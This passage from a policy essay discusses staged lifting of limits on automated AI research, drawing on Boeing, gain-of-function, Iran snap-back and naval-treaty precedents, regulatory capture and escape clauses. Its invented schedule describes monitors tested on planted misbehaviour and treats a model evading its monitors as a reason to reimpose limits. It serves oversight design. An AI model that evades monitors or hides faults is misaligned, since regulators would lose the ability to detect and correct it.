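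The length of the probation depends on how slowly problems emerge. Suppose they take two months to appear on average, and a problem that is still hidden is equally likely to appear in any week. The share still hidden after *t* months is then *e*^(−*t*/2), or 22% after three months and 5% after six. About 95% of problems therefore appear within a probation three times as long as the average delay.

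Some problems take far longer to appear, so inspectors have to look for faults during probation. Waiting alone would not have exposed the closed valves on Davis-Besse's gas analyser.

### A schedule for automated AI research

The tests and times in this schedule are invented. They assume that problems take an average of one month to appear in the first two steps, then two, three and four months in the later steps, as the models become more capable and their faults harder to find.

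| What becomes legal | Test before it begins | Probation | What sends a developer back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research by existing models | Inspectors can read logs of all the AI's work, and can stop it within an hour in a drill | 3 months | Unlogged work, or a "safety" project that mainly makes models more capable |
| Small experiments, each using at most 0.1% of the computing power of a frontier training run | Monitors catch all of 300 planted cases of misbehaviour | 3 months | A run above the limit, or a copy of a model outside the approved site |
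| General AI research by existing models | Monitors catch all of 3,000 planted cases, and an outside team fails to steal a model | 6 months | Serious misbehaviour that the monitors missed, or progress above an agreed pace |
| Research by new models, trained with no more effective compute than existing ones | The regulator accepts a safety case for each model | 9 months | A model that evades its monitors, or has abilities its safety case did not cover |
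| Full-scale training, one run at a time | Smaller runs have matched the developer's forecasts, and the regulator accepts a safety case up to a stated size | 12 months | Abilities above the forecast at a scheduled check, or a serious incident |

Safety research comes first, as it did when OpenAI moved its work on Astra to more secure systems. The third step uses models whose faults the regulator already knows something about. The fourth introduces new models without making them larger, so that if something goes wrong, inspectors can tell whether novelty or scale caused it.

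If nothing went wrong, full-scale training would begin after 21 months. But if each month carried a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 66% chance of at least one in that time. A single alarm should therefore send a developer back one step, and only a serious incident should send it back to the beginning.

The return should take effect immediately, and any dispute about it should come afterwards. In the first four steps, the regulator might have 30 days to confirm the problem in writing, and if it didn't, the developer could resume. For full-scale training, the developer would have to show that it had fixed the problem before resuming.

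### Raising the limit on 737 MAX production

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2024), each of the 171 grounded planes could fly again once it had passed a detailed inspection. But Boeing could not raise MAX production above 38 planes a month until the agency was satisfied that the company had resolved its quality control problems.

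The FAA and Boeing agreed that any increase would depend on six indicators, according to AirInsight. They checked the indicators monthly, and the results had to stay good for a set number of months, much as banking law requires four good quarters before a parent company's guarantee ends. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* lists what the six measure, including staff proficiency, hours spent redoing work and unfinished jobs on planes leaving the factory, but not the values they have to reach. One indicator was still below its threshold in mid-2025, Aerospace America reported, and Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said the company would fix it before asking for an increase. He did not name the indicator.

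That October, the FAA raised the limit to 42 after inspecting the production lines, but it did not change its oversight of Boeing (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). In May 2026, the FAA approved 47 a month after Boeing had tested its system at that rate. Ortberg plans to raise the rate by another five about every six months (AviationPros, *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*). By September, output was taking longer than expected to settle at 47 because wing production had lagged (Airways Magazine, *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*). Boeing now aims for 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*).

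For much of 2024, partly because of a strike, Boeing built far fewer planes than its limit of 38 a month, which it reached only in the second quarter of 2025. Good results during the slow period would have been little evidence of how the factory would perform when busy. Probation for an AI developer should likewise count only the time when the developer is using its new permission.

The FAA also returned some of Boeing's power to certify its own planes. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks, according to the FAA (2025). This lets the agency compare Boeing's decisions with its own. An AI regulator could let a company's reviewers approve a randomly chosen half of its experiments, handle the other half itself, and check whether more of the company-approved experiments went wrong.

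Boeing's steps, which each raise production by about 11%, are too small to copy directly. An AI regulator that raised a cap on computing power by 11% every six months would need 11 years to raise it tenfold. If training methods improved threefold a year, they alone would raise effective compute by 73% every six months. The regulator would therefore have to set each step in effective compute and estimate how much the methods had improved. It would also need to take larger steps than the FAA, although it has less experience and cannot withdraw a stolen model from use the way the FAA can ground a plane.

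### The pause on risky virus research

On 17 October 2014, the US government paused funding for certain *gain-of-function* experiments, which alter viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. The pause covered work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It followed safety lapses at federal laboratories, including one in which National Institutes of Health (NIH) staff had improperly stored five potentially harmful agents, according to Chemistry World's *US biomedical agency lifts three-year-old funding freeze on ‘gain-of-function’ studies*.

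The government said at the start that the pause would last until it adopted a new policy after broad deliberation. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, the day the health department published a framework for deciding which experiments to fund (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)). Having the framework was a condition for lifting the ban (BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017)). Under the framework, independent experts first examine each proposal's safety, benefits, risks and ethics.

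The pause could end once a review process existed, without anyone having to show that the viruses had become safer to work with. This gave the pause a clear end, but it could not settle whether the research was worth the danger. One critic quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* was "not persuaded" that the potential benefit exceeded the potential harm. An AI law with the same exit condition would need a minimum standard for the reviewers' work, or the government could end the restriction by setting up a weak committee.

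The change was also more gradual than it looks from the dates. NIH had assessed and funded some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, and afterwards it still had to approve each project. Lifting restrictions project by project suits small, separate AI experiments, but it works less well if hundreds of experiments that each look harmless can add up to a much better training method.

CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* points out that the framework left open how scientists should report dangerous findings in journals. A government can't recall a method once it is published, even though it can stop paying for the experiment at any time.

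### How snap-back worked in the Iran nuclear deal

In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. In return, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions through resolution 2231. The resolution included a way to bring them back, which Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*, set out:

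1. A country in the deal takes its complaint through the deal's dispute procedure, which normally lasts up to 35 days.
2. If it is still dissatisfied, it notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions *lifted*. If no member has proposed one within 10 days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically.

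The wording of the proposal matters because each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto. Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary proposal to restore sanctions. Under resolution 2231, the United States, Britain or France could instead veto the proposal to keep them lifted. That proposal also needed nine votes out of 15, so it could fail without any veto.

Britain, France and Germany began the dispute procedure in January 2020, after Iran had abandoned the last of the deal's operational limits. The deadline was soon extended indefinitely, and the three countries did not notify the Council until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire.

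On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained (Mishra (2025), *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A second attempt a week later failed by the same margin (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The sanctions returned on 28 September (Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*) at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, when it was still 27 September in New York.

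The final stage took only a month, but the three countries had waited more than five years to start it. They reportedly wanted to save the deal, and snap-back would have restored all the old sanctions at once. An AI regulator whose only response was drastic might hesitate for the same reason. This is another reason to send developers back one step at a time.

### The dispute over the returned sanctions

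Russia and China say that snap-back never took effect. Russia argues that the United States, Britain, France and Germany lost the right to use it by violating the deal. Russia and China both stress in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* that the United States left the deal in 2018. But Britain, France and Germany, which triggered snap-back, had stayed in the deal.

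Another argument, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), is that the process has to start with a referral to the deal's dispute procedure. Britain, France and Germany replied that they had made such a referral in January 2020, according to another United Nations (2025) document.

Russia and China hold that UN sanctions on Iran ended for good on 18 October 2025, while Britain and its allies hold that every UN member must enforce them. An AI law could avoid part of a similar dispute by specifying who may trigger the return of restrictions and whether they keep that right after breaking the rules themselves.

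Nobody has a reliable independent account of how well countries have complied since. The Council has not agreed on a chair for its sanctions committee, so the committee cannot work. Russia and China also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel that is meant to investigate violations. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 members supported (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026)). Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions. Countries could instead form a monitoring team outside the Council, as several did after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea (The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)).

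Sievers and Daws noted in 2020 that Resolution 2231 did not explicitly say who would supervise the sanctions if they came back. They presumed that the old committee would return, and probably the expert panel too, but both needed appointments that Russia and China could block. An AI law should therefore keep inspectors employed and inside the companies throughout the relaxation, so that restoring the restrictions does not depend on new appointments or a new budget.

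Iran's nuclear programme is also harder to monitor than before. Inspectors have not been able to verify its enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, before snap-back began. They had estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, according to Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). But Iran has also been at war for much of the year, so its conduct is weak evidence of whether restored sanctions change behaviour.

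### What a return cannot undo

The main objection to staged release is that snap-back could stop the next training run but not take back the models and methods gained during the relaxation. Iran likewise still had its uranium and its engineers' experience after the sanctions came back in 2025.

How damaging the objection is depends on how early the regulator spots the danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that full release leads to a disaster costing $10 trillion, an expected loss of $500 billion. A staged release reveals the danger 80% of the time. If it does, the regulator stops, but a share *s* of the loss has already become unavoidable. In billions of dollars, the expected loss is then

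500 × (0.8*s* + 0.2)

The expected loss falls to $108 billion if *s* is 2%, but only to $300 billion if *s* is 50%. If staging also costs $100 billion in delayed benefits, it is worth doing only when *s* is below 75%. Staging is therefore a poor defence against a danger that is already at full strength when it first appears, such as a stolen model that can design a pandemic virus.

Some designs would keep *s* low:

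- Permission could cover a fixed amount of computing power and not a period of time. Once a developer had used it up, it would have to stop until the regulator approved more, so a slow regulator would not let the gains pile up.
- Developers could store new models in a facility that needs separate keys from the company and the regulator. A return would lock the models away, provided that nobody had copied them.
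- The law could forbid developers to publish new methods or model weights until the probation ended.
- One or two developers could go first, so that fewer people learned any dangerous method. But they would gain a lead over everyone else.
- A returning cap could be lower than the old one. If methods improved 1.7-fold during six months of relaxation and would have improved 1.2-fold anyway, the regulator would have to set the cap about 30% lower to cancel the difference.

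The lower cap offsets better methods only in future training runs, so a regulator would also need existing models to be stored under two keys. Storage alone would not be enough, because researchers would keep what they had learned. The fixed allowance of computing power would limit how much either measure had to contain.

### Whether developers would hide problems

A developer that expects a problem to cost it its permission has a reason not to report it. Let *V* be what the developer loses by going back a step, *d* the chance that the regulator discovers a hidden problem, and *F* the extra penalty for hiding it. Reporting the problem costs *V*. Hiding it costs *d*(*V* + *F*) on average, so honesty pays only if

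*F* > *V*(1 − *d*)/*d*

If *V* is $1 billion and *d* is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion. If a developer that reports its own problem loses only a quarter of *V*, because it can return to the higher step sooner, the penalty has to exceed only $250 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 80% would lower the required penalty to the same level without any leniency.

Penalties in aviation can be far smaller than that. The FAA sought $3.1 million from Boeing for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, much less than the price of a single 737 MAX. The agency has relied more on finding problems itself. In *Press Conference on Boeing's Roadmap for Continuous Improvement*, Whitaker, then head of the FAA, promised more inspectors in the factories and more feedback from employees. He also said Boeing would strengthen its system for anonymous reports. Boeing says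 it has since made that system more confidential and now tells employees what happens to their reports.

This evidence doesn't show how often the production limit led Boeing's managers or staff to keep quiet, and there is no comparable evidence for AI developers. But the incentive to keep quiet is strong enough that a regulator should not judge whether a probation has gone well by developers' own incident reports alone. Its inspectors need direct access to the logs, and employees need a way to contact the inspectors without going through the company. The regulator should be lenient about problems that a developer reports promptly, but not about a serious incident that the developer caused by ignoring the rules.

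## Why companies and agencies may want a restriction to stay

Companies usually want restrictions on them lifted, but a company that is already ahead can profit from a restriction that also binds its rivals. The jobs of the officials who enforce the restriction may also depend on it. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. A captured regulator could keep a restriction on automated AI research after the danger had passed, or set exit conditions that only the largest companies could meet.

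### Who gains from a halt

A halt on training freezes the companies' ranking. The leader can go on selling its existing models without fear that a rival will overtake it, and it saves the cost of training the next one. Let *s* be what it saves each month, *q* the chance that a rival would have overtaken it that month, *K* the profit it would then have lost, and *g* the profit it gives up because its own next model comes a month later. The leader gains from another month of the halt if

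*s* + *qK* > *g*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *s* is $500 million, *q* is 5%, *K* is $20 billion and *g* is $1 billion. The leader then gains $500 million a month. A challenger with the same costs but no leading position to protect loses $500 million a month.

The leading company gains much less from a cap set at the current frontier than from a halt on all training, because its rivals can catch up to the cap. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Meta could close that gap under a cap but not under a halt.

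Rules also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 40% for one with $50 million. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged this in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media. According to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026), he said a company as large as Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, but a smaller company just starting out might struggle.

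An agency could hold on to a restriction even if no company had lobbied it to. Enforcing the restriction brings staff, a budget and influence, which the agency could lose when the restriction ends. The public would also blame officials for a disaster that happened after they lifted the restriction, while few people would notice that keeping it had delayed a medicine by two years.

### Stigler and Higgs

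The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies that each stand to gain millions will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will not. He found that in the 1930s, states tended to allow heavier trucks where trucks threatened the railways less. A better-known example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and, according to Townhall, never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years.

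The end of that board is evidence against Stigler. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most major carriers had opposed it, and the board closed at the end of 1984. In the 1970s Congress also passed pollution and workplace safety laws that many industries fought. Organised companies have an advantage, but they can lose when enough voters and politicians take an interest. A restriction on AI would attract far more interest than truck weights did.

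In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would have had without the crisis. For example, US employers still withhold federal income tax from wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War. The federal government also took control of the states' employment offices during the war. Congress wanted to hand them back when the war ended, but a presidential veto kept them under federal direction, according to *Postlude to War*, part of an official history of the US war effort.

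Much of the wartime government did disappear. The armed forces peaked at 12.3 million members and discharged them far faster than military leaders had planned, because troops and their families pressured Congress. Federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948. It grew again during the Cold War, but that was a new conflict. Higgs's claim is hard to test because nobody can observe how large the government would have been without the crisis. His case is stronger for legal powers than for spending.

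Anthropic's promise to give the government early access to its models outlasted the export controls of 2026, which fits Higgs's pattern. But it doesn't show that such leftover rules are wasteful, since some of them should remain if the danger does.

### The dispute of 1944

In 1944 the US government had to decide when factories could go back to making civilian goods. The military was beginning to cancel contracts, and many of the factories that fell idle first belonged to smaller companies. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, wanted to let them switch back early, while the larger contractors finished their war orders.

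The Army and Navy feared that workers would leave war plants for jobs that would last into peacetime. Large contractors had a commercial reason to agree, because smaller companies that started civilian production early could take their customers. Time reported that Nelson called the dispute "a failure to agree on assumptions". The Army thought shortages of radar, heavy trucks and bombs were too severe for anyone to discuss civilian production. Some of Nelson's own staff thought the hardest part of war production was over.

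Nelson announced his plan in June. While he was ill with pneumonia, his colleagues shelved the order that would have begun the change, according to Time's *TRANSITION*. His deputy, Charles E. Wilson, who had run General Electric, had the military's support. The White House then imposed a compromise that phased in Nelson's measures. The most important was "spot authorisation", which began in mid-August and let a factory make civilian goods if the war effort needed neither its machines nor its workers. Within weeks, President Roosevelt had sent Nelson on a mission to China, Wilson had resigned, and a new chairman had taken over.

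Spot authorisation produced few civilian goods. Even that production stopped after the German offensive of December 1944 because of the Army's demands, and the board revived the scheme the following spring, as Time reported.

The military therefore got most of the delay it wanted, and smaller companies got little head start on the large contractors. The historian Barton Bernstein later argued that the policy had protected the dominant companies. But the December offensive suggests that the Army's worries about supplies were reasonable, and the Army could have been sincere even though its allies in industry profited. So few factories had a chance to use Nelson's plan that it is hard to know whether it would have changed anyone's market share.

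After Japan surrendered, the US government quickly released companies from their war contracts. It had cancelled 303,000 contracts during the war and had settled all but 52,000 of them by the end of 1945. It also had to remove its machines from private factories within 60 days of receiving an inventory, and missed that deadline in fewer than 6% of cases. *Postlude to War* describes how the government had prepared for this. Congress had passed the rules a year earlier, and a new office had trained officials and company staff to use them.

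Selling surplus government property went much worse. Congress tried to prevent monopoly by requiring the Attorney General to approve the sale of any plant worth over $10 million. It also gave small businesses, veterans and farmers priority as buyers, after federal agencies and the states. According to the official history, these preferences made the property much harder to sell. An AI law that favoured small companies could likewise delay lifting the restrictions for everyone.

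### The charge against the AI laboratories

Critics make a similar accusation about the leading AI companies' calls to slow down. Anthropic called for a slowdown in June 2026, days after confidentially filing for a stock-market listing. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American.

After Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. His post, printed in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), said that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed neither permission nor an antitrust exemption to form a "cartel". He also objected to an approval process that would override product liability, and said that METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to police its competitors. Federal Trade Commission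 chairman Andrew Ferguson said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*.

After Amodei's second essay in November, Sacks said more specifically that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted a law to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece, points out that frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford, while a run of 10²⁷ costs about $1.4 billion.

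If Sacks is right about the lobbying, this is the strongest evidence for his charge, because a law aimed at frontier research has little need to cover such small runs. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks, so the number itself is not suspicious. Sacks also thinks a startup adapting someone else's model of that size would "presumably" fall under all the same rules. Legislators could prevent this by counting only the computing power the startup adds.

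### The Chinese reaction

The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". It said Amodei's real aim was to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026) reports. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

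Amodei says he wants to preserve the American lead. In his essay, he calls for controls on chip exports and a crackdown on *distillation*, training a model on the output of a rival's model. Both measures would also protect Anthropic's sales. But according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, he proposes in the same essay a deal with China that would limit the use of AI to automate AI development. That limit would also restrain Anthropic, so containing China cannot be the essay's only purpose.

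### The replies

Alberto, who writes the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, defends Amodei by noting that he was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to shape it. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* accepts that regulation often helps established companies but considers Anthropic sincere. It adds that supporting regulation has been good for business because it helps the company recruit researchers. Since sincerity and self-interest would both lead Anthropic to support regulation, its public support cannot show which matters more.

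Sacrifices would be better evidence. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. It has postponed its next training run, and it committed to embedded evaluators before any law required them. Investors do not seem to have minded the latest measures. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters as reporting that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced them, though a single day's price can move for many reasons. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the company is giving up far too little and that its 14-day waiting period is hopelessly inadequate.

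A company that slows down alone, as Sacks advises, may lose its lead to rivals without making anyone much safer, so even a company that cared only about safety would want a common rule. The details of the rule a company requests therefore reveal more about its motives than the request itself. A waiting period that covered only the most capable models would burden Anthropic and spare most startups, while a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden both.

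Townhall also objects that the September essay omits product liability, which costs a company more when its products do more harm. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the company's draft bill would leave the states' common law on liability in place. He also says the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, with support from an independent evaluator. This would make it harder for a captured agency to act alone. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi prints Cimino's statement but still rejects the bill, partly because it would override state laws without setting a very strong federal standard. A company can also benefit from capture by getting a weak rule.

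### Pressure for early release

Many companies would fight to end a restriction. Zuckerberg has said that delaying American models "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership, according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*. He also has a commercial interest, because Meta is trying to catch up with the companies that want common rules.

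The leaders could also change sides. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno, reports that before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. In the earlier formula, a company wants release once *g* exceeds *s* + *qK*, which becomes more likely as its existing models age and customers start waiting for something better. A leader might therefore welcome the first three months of a halt but lobby hard against the second year.

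Companies that expect to win the next round of competition will want the restriction lifted early, and those that expect to lose will want it to stay, so a regulator could face pressure from both directions. Neither group's position is much evidence of how dangerous the research is.

### Making capture harder

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets five criteria for policies on pacing AI. One is to avoid creating a regulatory system likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. Another is to avoid putting more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. The two can conflict when a cautious laboratory is also one of the largest. If pacing became necessary, Fist and colleagues would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would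 do less harm than a complete halt, but the companies with the best existing models would gain most from selling more of them.

Several safeguards could help to meet the criterion on concentrated power.

When the agency publishes its reasons for each renewal, it could include an estimate of which companies would gain from it. Smaller developers and customers could reply before the agency decides. This would expose a renewal that did little for safety, unless the agency had to redact most of the evidence.

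An agency could also let companies resume on equal terms. Suppose four companies apply for release, and the agency reviews them one at a time, taking three months each. The first resumes nine months before the last, which is longer than the usual gap between leading US companies. The agency could avoid this by releasing everyone who had passed by a set date. It should not wait for every company to pass, because a company that was falling behind could then hold back the rest by failing. Equal terms can also favour large companies. In 1944, a common starting date would have made small factories that stood idle wait for the biggest contractors.

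Exempting training runs below the frontier would protect most startups, but a fixed threshold would eventually exempt too much. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁵ operations could match today's run of 10²⁷ in a little over four years. Legislators could start with a high threshold and have the agency lower it as methods improve, or add a test of what each model can do.

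Reviewers should have no stake in the result. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg wants a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators". The agency could pay reviewers from a levy on all developers and assign them itself, so that no company could choose a friendly one. It could also bar them from owning AI shares or joining a developer soon after a review. Very strict rules would exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models, so the agency might have to accept some past connections to developers and disclose them.

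Finally, a sunset clause on the agency's power to restrict research would require officials to persuade the legislature that the restriction was still needed. If the monitoring staff were permanent, most officials could admit that the restriction was no longer needed without losing their jobs.

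## Escape clauses for when a rival state carries on

Companies that want a restriction lifted can also cite foreign competition. A US restriction on automated AI research would not bind developers in China, so the United States could lose its lead and still face whatever those developers built. An *escape clause* frees a party from a restriction when a stated outside event occurs. Without one, legislators who fear a rival may refuse to pass the restriction, or repeal all of it at the first alarming report. But if the clause is loosely worded, opponents can end the restriction by claiming that a foreign laboratory is catching up.

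In a domestic law, the escape clause needs a trigger that has not happened yet, such as the rival training a model above a stated level of capability or coming within a stated number of months of the leader. The rival has not promised to stop, and legislators expect it to continue, so a clause triggered merely by the rival carrying on would end the restriction on its first day.

### The escalator clauses of the naval treaties

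The London naval treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the United States, Britain and Japan could own. France and Italy did not accept these caps. The treaty's *escalator clause*, printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, let each of the three exceed a cap if it thought that new ships built by a country outside the caps materially affected its security. That country had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then add in proportion.

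Britain and Japan used the clause in 1936, shortly before the caps expired, to keep old ships. Britain kept five cruisers, and Japan kept one in response, according to *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan also wanted to keep more submarines than its cap allowed. It cited national defence but did not point to any new ships built by an outsider. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that the United States accepted Japan as the "sole judge" of its own needs. This concession did little harm so late in the treaty's life, but it turned a clause about outsiders' ships into a general permission to exceed the caps.

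In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without Japan. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that the two limits had different escape clauses.

The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five powers that signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept 14 inches by 1 April 1937. Japan declined on 27 March, the Foreign Secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1937). No investigation was needed, because it was easy to verify whether every power had agreed by the deadline. The United States asked the other powers once more in June, then fitted 16-inch guns to battleships it had designed for 14-inch ones, according to Military Wiki. Britain had already decided to keep 14-inch guns on the ships it was building, whatever Japan did, the Southland Times reported in *Japan's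 Refusal to Limit Guns* (1937).

The clause on size was harder to use. If an outsider authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship, each party could exceed the limits as far as it thought its security required, but it first had to explain exactly what it planned and why. The parties would then consult for three months and try to keep the increase small.

In February 1938, the three governments asked Japan what it was building. Britain's note, printed in the Manawatu Standard's *Text of Notes* (1938), warned that Britain would assume Japan was exceeding the limits unless Japan gave the information and assurances by 20 February. Japan refused. But Hull privately admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to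 the Secretary of State* that France had been unable to establish that there was one either. Later in March, Hull proposed in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* telling the other parties that Japan's silence left "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

The suspicion was correct. In November 1937, Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato, which had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons. Even pessimistic estimates of its size had been too low. In December 1936, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1936) had reported that naval attachés in Tokyo thought ships of 50,000 tons possible.

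Consultation limited the three governments' response. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* reports that the United States wanted no new ceiling, while Britain argued that even a high one was better than none. In May, Hull offered 45,000 tons as the lowest ceiling he would accept. The three governments agreed to it on 30 June and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain added that it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the present, according to Hansard (1938). The Second World War effectively ended the treaty 14 months later, so nobody knows how long the new ceiling would have lasted.

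Using the clause also gave Japan an excuse. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported in April 1938 that Japanese naval circles said larger US ships would compel Japan to build bigger ones. By then, Japan had already been building the Yamato for five months.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 had no agreed procedure for ending it. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop US tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks began on 31 October. A week later, Eisenhower announced that the Soviet Union was still testing (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958). The United States could then have resumed its own tests, but chose not to.

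Pressure to resume testing grew even without new Soviet tests. Time reported in 1959 that New York Governor Nelson Rockefeller wanted to resume because the country could not "afford to fall behind". Secretary of State Christian Herter privately preferred to continue the moratorium week to week while reserving the right to end it, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*. In his December 1959 *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower said the United States would be free to resume testing after the end of the year but would announce any tests in advance.

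The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, after long, unannounced preparation. President Kennedy resumed underground tests that month. The US State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961) judged it very unlikely that newly developed Soviet designs could become usable weapons within the next few months. The United States could therefore have spent several weeks consulting before it resumed. A developer can start using a new AI model within days of training it, so an escape clause for AI would have to work faster, or take effect when the rival began a large training run instead of when it finished.

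### Withdrawal for "supreme interests"

Later arms treaties let a country leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 require three months' notice. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required six months. All except the Partial Test Ban Treaty also require the country to say what the events are, but no other party can overrule its judgement.

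The events need not involve a breach. When the United States gave notice in 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, it cited possible missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, not cheating by Russia. By contrast, it left the INF Treaty in 2019 over a Russian missile that it had publicly called a violation for almost five years.

Countries can also manipulate the notice period. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In 2003 it claimed it needed to wait only one more day. An AI law could prevent this by restarting the notice period whenever someone withdraws a notice.

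Withdrawal ends all of a country's obligations under the treaty, while the naval clause let countries raise one limit and keep the rest. The naval approach suits AI better, because a rival's faster training runs are no reason to stop protecting models from theft.

### Why using the clause should cost something

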